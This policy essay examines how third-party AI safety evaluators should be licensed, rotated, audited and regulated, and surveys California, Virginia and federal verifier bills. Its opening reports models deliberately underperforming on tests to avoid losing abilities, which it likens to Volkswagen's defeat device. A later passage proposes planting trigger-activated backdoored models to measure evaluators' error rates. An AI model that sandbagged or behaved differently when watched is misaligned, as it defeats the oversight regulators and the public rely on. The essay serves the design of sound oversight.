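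A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Apollo Research reported in 2024 that some models gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developer to remove their arithmetic ability. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars carried software that recognized the official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only then. Training can give an AI model a similar habit that nobody intended. An evaluator can disguise its tests as ordinary use, or retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities it is not showing. Both methods need closer access than a customer has, so the clause should guarantee that access and require evaluators to report how they checked for this behavior.

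Developers will still want to know in advance which methods satisfy the requirement. The regulator can publish a list of accepted methods while allowing others, but a developer in a hurry will pick one from the list. If the list has only one method, the effect is the same as naming a benchmark in the rule. The regulator should therefore list at least two, from different owners.

### Licences and a second evaluator

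Patents matter less in AI testing than in table saws, but an evaluator may need test questions, software or biological data that somebody else owns. The rewritten clause requires the owners to promise, before the rule becomes final, to license these to every accredited evaluator at a published price. It also binds anyone who later buys the rights. SawStop's founder made a looser promise and then sold the company. The Clean Air Act lets courts order licences, but nobody has used that power, so relying on a court to order one afterwards would be unwise.

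Some owners will refuse, leaving the regulator without a good test. Setting the price too low would also discourage people from writing new tests, though the sums are small. At $50,000 a test, an owner who spent $2 million writing a set of questions would recover the money within a year if evaluators used it in all 40 tests.

The requirement for a second evaluator keeps a single evaluator from becoming a bottleneck for approvals on the first day. The two must have different owners and use different test software, since a second evaluator adds little choice if both rely on the same product, as truckers found with their logging devices. Illinois chose a simpler remedy and delayed audits until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says this gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A delay gives firms time to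 enter the market, but the audit requirement takes effect even if they don't.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies and the administration set that deadline on December 3, under an accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls nonbinding. All six companies will therefore be looking for auditors in the same four weeks, before their January deadlines for control standards. The auditors they hire will have a head start if the arrangement later becomes law.

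If the rule took effect only once a second evaluator was ready, developers could block it indefinitely, because they decide who gets access to their models. The rewritten clause therefore takes effect after 12 months even if no second evaluator is ready, with a public evaluator as the backup. During those months people are exposed to whatever the tests would have caught, which is a serious drawback when several generations of models may come out in a year.

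Extra evaluators also cost money. If each spends $4 million a year on specialists and secure facilities, two evaluators sharing 40 tests a year must charge $200,000 per test to cover that expense, and five must charge $500,000. Keeping five instead of two would cost the industry $12 million a year, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every two hours. The added cost would be a larger burden for a smaller developer just above the threshold.

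### Rotation and error rates

If developers choose among accredited evaluators, they can choose the most lenient. Under the rewritten clause, the regulator assigns an evaluator to each test, and no evaluator may test the same developer more than three times in a row. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund makes their reports more accurate. Rotation also makes evaluators easier to replace, because several of them learn how each developer's systems work.

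If the regulator assigns evaluators, developers can't bargain over the fee. The regulator could restore some competition by asking evaluators to bid each year for a share of the tests, with no evaluator getting more than perhaps half. Rotating evaluators also means that new teams must regularly spend time learning what the previous team already knew, and that more people see a developer's secrets.

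To measure evaluators' error rates, the regulator can send them models whose abilities it already knows. It might train a model to give dangerous help only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, mix it in with ordinary models, and count how many evaluators find the problem. It should include harmless models too, or an evaluator could get a perfect record by failing every model.

Testing an evaluator with ten planted models would give the regulator limited evidence of its quality. An evaluator that misses 30% of dangerous models has only a 3% chance of catching all ten, so a perfect score is good evidence of quality. But an evaluator that misses 10% has only a 35% chance of a perfect score, so even a good evaluator will usually miss at least one. The regulator should publish the number of trials along with the rate. It would also take on the risk of building dangerous models and keeping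 them from leaking.

### Records and test questions

When one of Canada's three certifiers of truck logs stopped working, its customers had to have their devices evaluated again. Portable records would make it easier to switch AI evaluators. The old evaluator would hand over its questions, software settings, the model's answers and the reasons for any judgments in a format set by the regulator, and the new one could repeat a sample to check the results.

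Existing laws contain pieces of this. Illinois requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, directs the state to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so a developer need not pay twice (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Neither law entitles a new evaluator to the old one's full file. That file would contain trade secrets and perhaps dangerous biological details, so each handover would add a risk of a leak.

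Test questions pose the same conflict between openness and secrecy. New evaluators need examples to check their methods against, but developers must not see the questions. As a compromise, the regulator could keep 1,000 secret questions, share them with accredited evaluators, and replace 250 each year. If an expert question costs $2,000 to write, the replacements would cost $500,000 a year. The regulator could publish most retired questions, but some biology questions would still be too dangerous to release.

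Renewing the test questions also exposes cheating. If a model scores 15% on questions that have been in use for three years and 40% on new ones of the same difficulty, somebody most likely trained it against the old questions, and the new score is more reliable.

### Disclosure and the review date

Unocal's part in California's gasoline standard shows why disclosure should be compulsory, even though SawStop's founders did not hide their interest in a saw rule. Under the rewritten clause, anyone who proposes wording for the rule or its test methods must list the patents, tests, services and investments that would gain from it. California's legislature already publishes a more limited disclosure. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verifiers of AI. The analysis does not have to identify the source's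 funders or what they sell.

The same disclosure duty would apply to academic proposals. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, but Clark works at Anthropic, which is stated on the first page of their article. Anthropic would have to buy the services the article recommends and would have a say in choosing among them. Such disclosure takes little effort and does not prevent lock-in by itself, but it helps legislators see which clauses need closer scrutiny.

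A review date limits how long a mistake can last. SB 813 requires regular review of the criteria for verifiers, and a federal draft bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence for using obsolete methods. The rewritten clause goes further by making each approved method lapse after two years unless the regulator renews it. Before renewing, the regulator must publish the number of active evaluators, each one's share of the tests, and the fees, waiting times and error rates.

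If the whole rule expired quickly, it would discourage new evaluators from entering the market. An evaluator that spends $4 million on a secure laboratory and runs 20 tests a year must recover $100,000 per test if the rule lasts two years, but only about $33,000 if it lasts six. So the test methods should expire, while the duty to test and the evaluators' accreditation continue.

### When price competition lowers quality

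Most of these changes should lower the price of testing, and lower prices can reduce quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines this trade-off in a different part of the AI industry. In the paper, one company owns a general AI model, and two competing firms pay once to adapt it to a specialized use with their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and again each time customers use the result. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, have adapted OpenAI's models into legal assistants.

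Qian and colleagues ask when government policy leaves consumers better off:

| Policy | When consumers gain | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| More price competition between the two firms | Only when computing or data preparation is expensive | Sometimes everyone gains |
| Subsidies for computing | Only when those costs are low | Sometimes everyone gains |
| More competition on quality | Always | The model's owner gains and the two firms lose |

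Price competition can fail to help consumers because a firm that earns less on each sale has less reason to spend on fine-tuning, so the product gets worse. When fine-tuning is expensive, firms presumably do little of it anyway, so consumers lose little quality in exchange for the lower price. As computing gets cheaper, policies that promote price competition may stop working and subsidies may start to work. Beijing's city government already commits 100 million yuan a year to such subsidies.

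The model has no safety rule and no evaluators, so it supports only a loose comparison. Evaluators also choose how much effort to put into each test, and they would probably put in less if a regulator assigned every test to the lowest bidder. Publishing evaluators' error rates resembles the quality policy, which works in all of the model's cases. But consumers in the model want better products, while a developer may prefer an evaluator that misses problems. If developers chose their own evaluators, published error rates might even help them find the worst ones. The rates are useful mainly to a regulator that gives better evaluators more of the work.

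### Private regulators that firms can choose between

Hadfield and Clark propose much more than a testing clause. They first proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2019 preprint, and their 2026 article describes the idea most fully. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators. Each company would have to buy regulation from one of them and could switch to another. The private regulators could write rules, monitor their clients, demand changes and collect fines.

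Hadfield and Clark propose licensed regulators to address two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and private standards bodies have the skill but aren't accountable to elected officials. Most members of the technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public must pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards. Licensed regulators would also earn money by inventing better ways to check AI, which they think government engineers have little incentive to do.

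In principle, private regulators would compete only on cost and convenience, not by lowering quality, because any that missed the government's target would lose its licence. This works only if the government can tell which regulators are missing the target.

A government can judge private regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose the clients of a careless regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careful one a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless regulator would still have a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes expertise that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks. They accept that it would need more technical staff.

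They acknowledge other weaknesses. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may not be enough business for several regulators. They also warn that one regulator might win most of the market, that switching might cost too much, and that regulators might help clients cheat. Governments could respond by limiting market share or making switching easier. A global market would help, since a regulator licensed in several countries can serve more clients. This works well for widely used products such as facial recognition. Frontier models come from the same few companies everywhere, so recognizing regulators across borders would spare those companies repeated tests but bring regulators few new customers.

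Hadfield and Clark also expect a government to find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. If it had only ten frontier developers to supervise, using private regulators would not reduce its work.

### Verifiers in state and federal bills

Legislators have taken up a narrower version of the idea, in which the government licenses or approves private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations, to check AI developers. These bodies do not write the rules or collect fines.

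| Law or bill | Who would check developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State-designated verifiers, if a developer chooses to hire one | Signed in September |
| Virginia SB 384 | Nobody yet, as officials are to study the idea | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Federally licensed verifiers | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Federally licensed verifiers | Introduced in July, since revised |
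| MONITOR Act | Federally licensed verifiers, with approval needed before release | New |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, new |

SB 813, which the office of its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, calls the first law of its kind in the nation, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A state agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for verifiers. It must consult startups as well as large companies, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. A verifier may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. It must also report yearly on its methods and any changes in funding that affect its independence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a special commission to set standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive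 reported.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, so no verifier is guaranteed customers. It does give developers a modest reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, its having passed an audit under the state's criteria is relevant, though it does not settle the case. California can therefore see how many verifiers appear before it decides whether to make hiring one compulsory. But the developers most in need of checking are the least likely to volunteer.

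The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the rewritten clause. The July version would require yearly audits of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest by licensed verifiers, according to BillTrack50. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would also monitor whether the market has enough verifiers. Monitoring would reveal a shortage but would not by itself delay these requirements. Fathom praises the bill for not mandating one particular testing method in the statute and for licensing competing verifiers.

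A more troubling clause in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would make verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies of 2008 as a warning, because the law shielded the agencies from liability for bad ratings and no government body formally supervised them. The draft does provide supervision, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could revoke a verifier's licence.

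The case for immunity is that a small verifier could not insure itself against a catastrophe, so full liability might leave the work to a few giant accounting firms, or to nobody. Capping damages at several times the fee would keep some pressure on verifiers without excluding small ones.

### A public evaluator

The SAFE AI Act would have the government, rather than private firms, test AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

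A public evaluator has no shareholders who would profit from a monopoly, and it can't lose a contract for writing a harsh report. It can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm should hold. It also doesn't need many customers, because a government can fund a team even if ten developers wouldn't bring in enough business to support it.

Support for a larger public role is broad. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking senators to let government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency that would handle AI safety tests, competition and data protection. They object to a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory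 Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. They argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a federal agency.

But a public evaluator is also a single approval body that developers could not replace, so a staff shortage there would delay every release. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, power to charge fees and permission to pay experts above normal government salaries. Later Congresses could cut that funding. Hadfield and Clark mention the Federal Aviation Administration, whose underfunded oversight of Boeing preceded two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

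Political pressure is a second danger. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Trump administration invoked export controls on national security grounds, which forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release as well. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations that left little for the public to inspect. An agency that can block any release should have to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and let developers challenge its decisions in court. Otherwise, developers will compete for its favor.

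Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim thinks is far too long given how fast AI is advancing.

The government could use different systems for different risks. A public body could test for biological and other weapons capabilities, where secrecy matters most and private evaluators have the fewest customers. Accredited private evaluators could handle the rest, while the public body keeps the secret questions, plants the test models and steps in when fewer than two private evaluators are available. Private evaluators could also repeat a sample of the public body's less sensitive tests, so that somebody would notice if it became slow or careless.
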